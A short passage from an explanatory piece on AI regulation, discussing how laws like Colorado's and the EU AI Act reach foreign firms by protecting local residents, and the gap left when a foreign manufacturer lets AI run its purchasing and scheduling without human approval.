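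Lawmakers can avoid much of this by basing a rule on where the affected person lives rather than where the firm is. Colorado's law protects people seeking jobs or services in Colorado. Cooley notes that the EU's AI Act applies to firms anywhere that place AI on the EU market. A foreign lender that wants European borrowers would have to provide the same oversight as a European one.

This works less well when a decision doesn't directly affect local customers. A foreign manufacturer could let AI run its purchasing and factory schedules, then export cheaper goods to a country where its competitors must have people approve the same decisions. Inspecting the goods at customs would not show how the manufacturer made those decisions.
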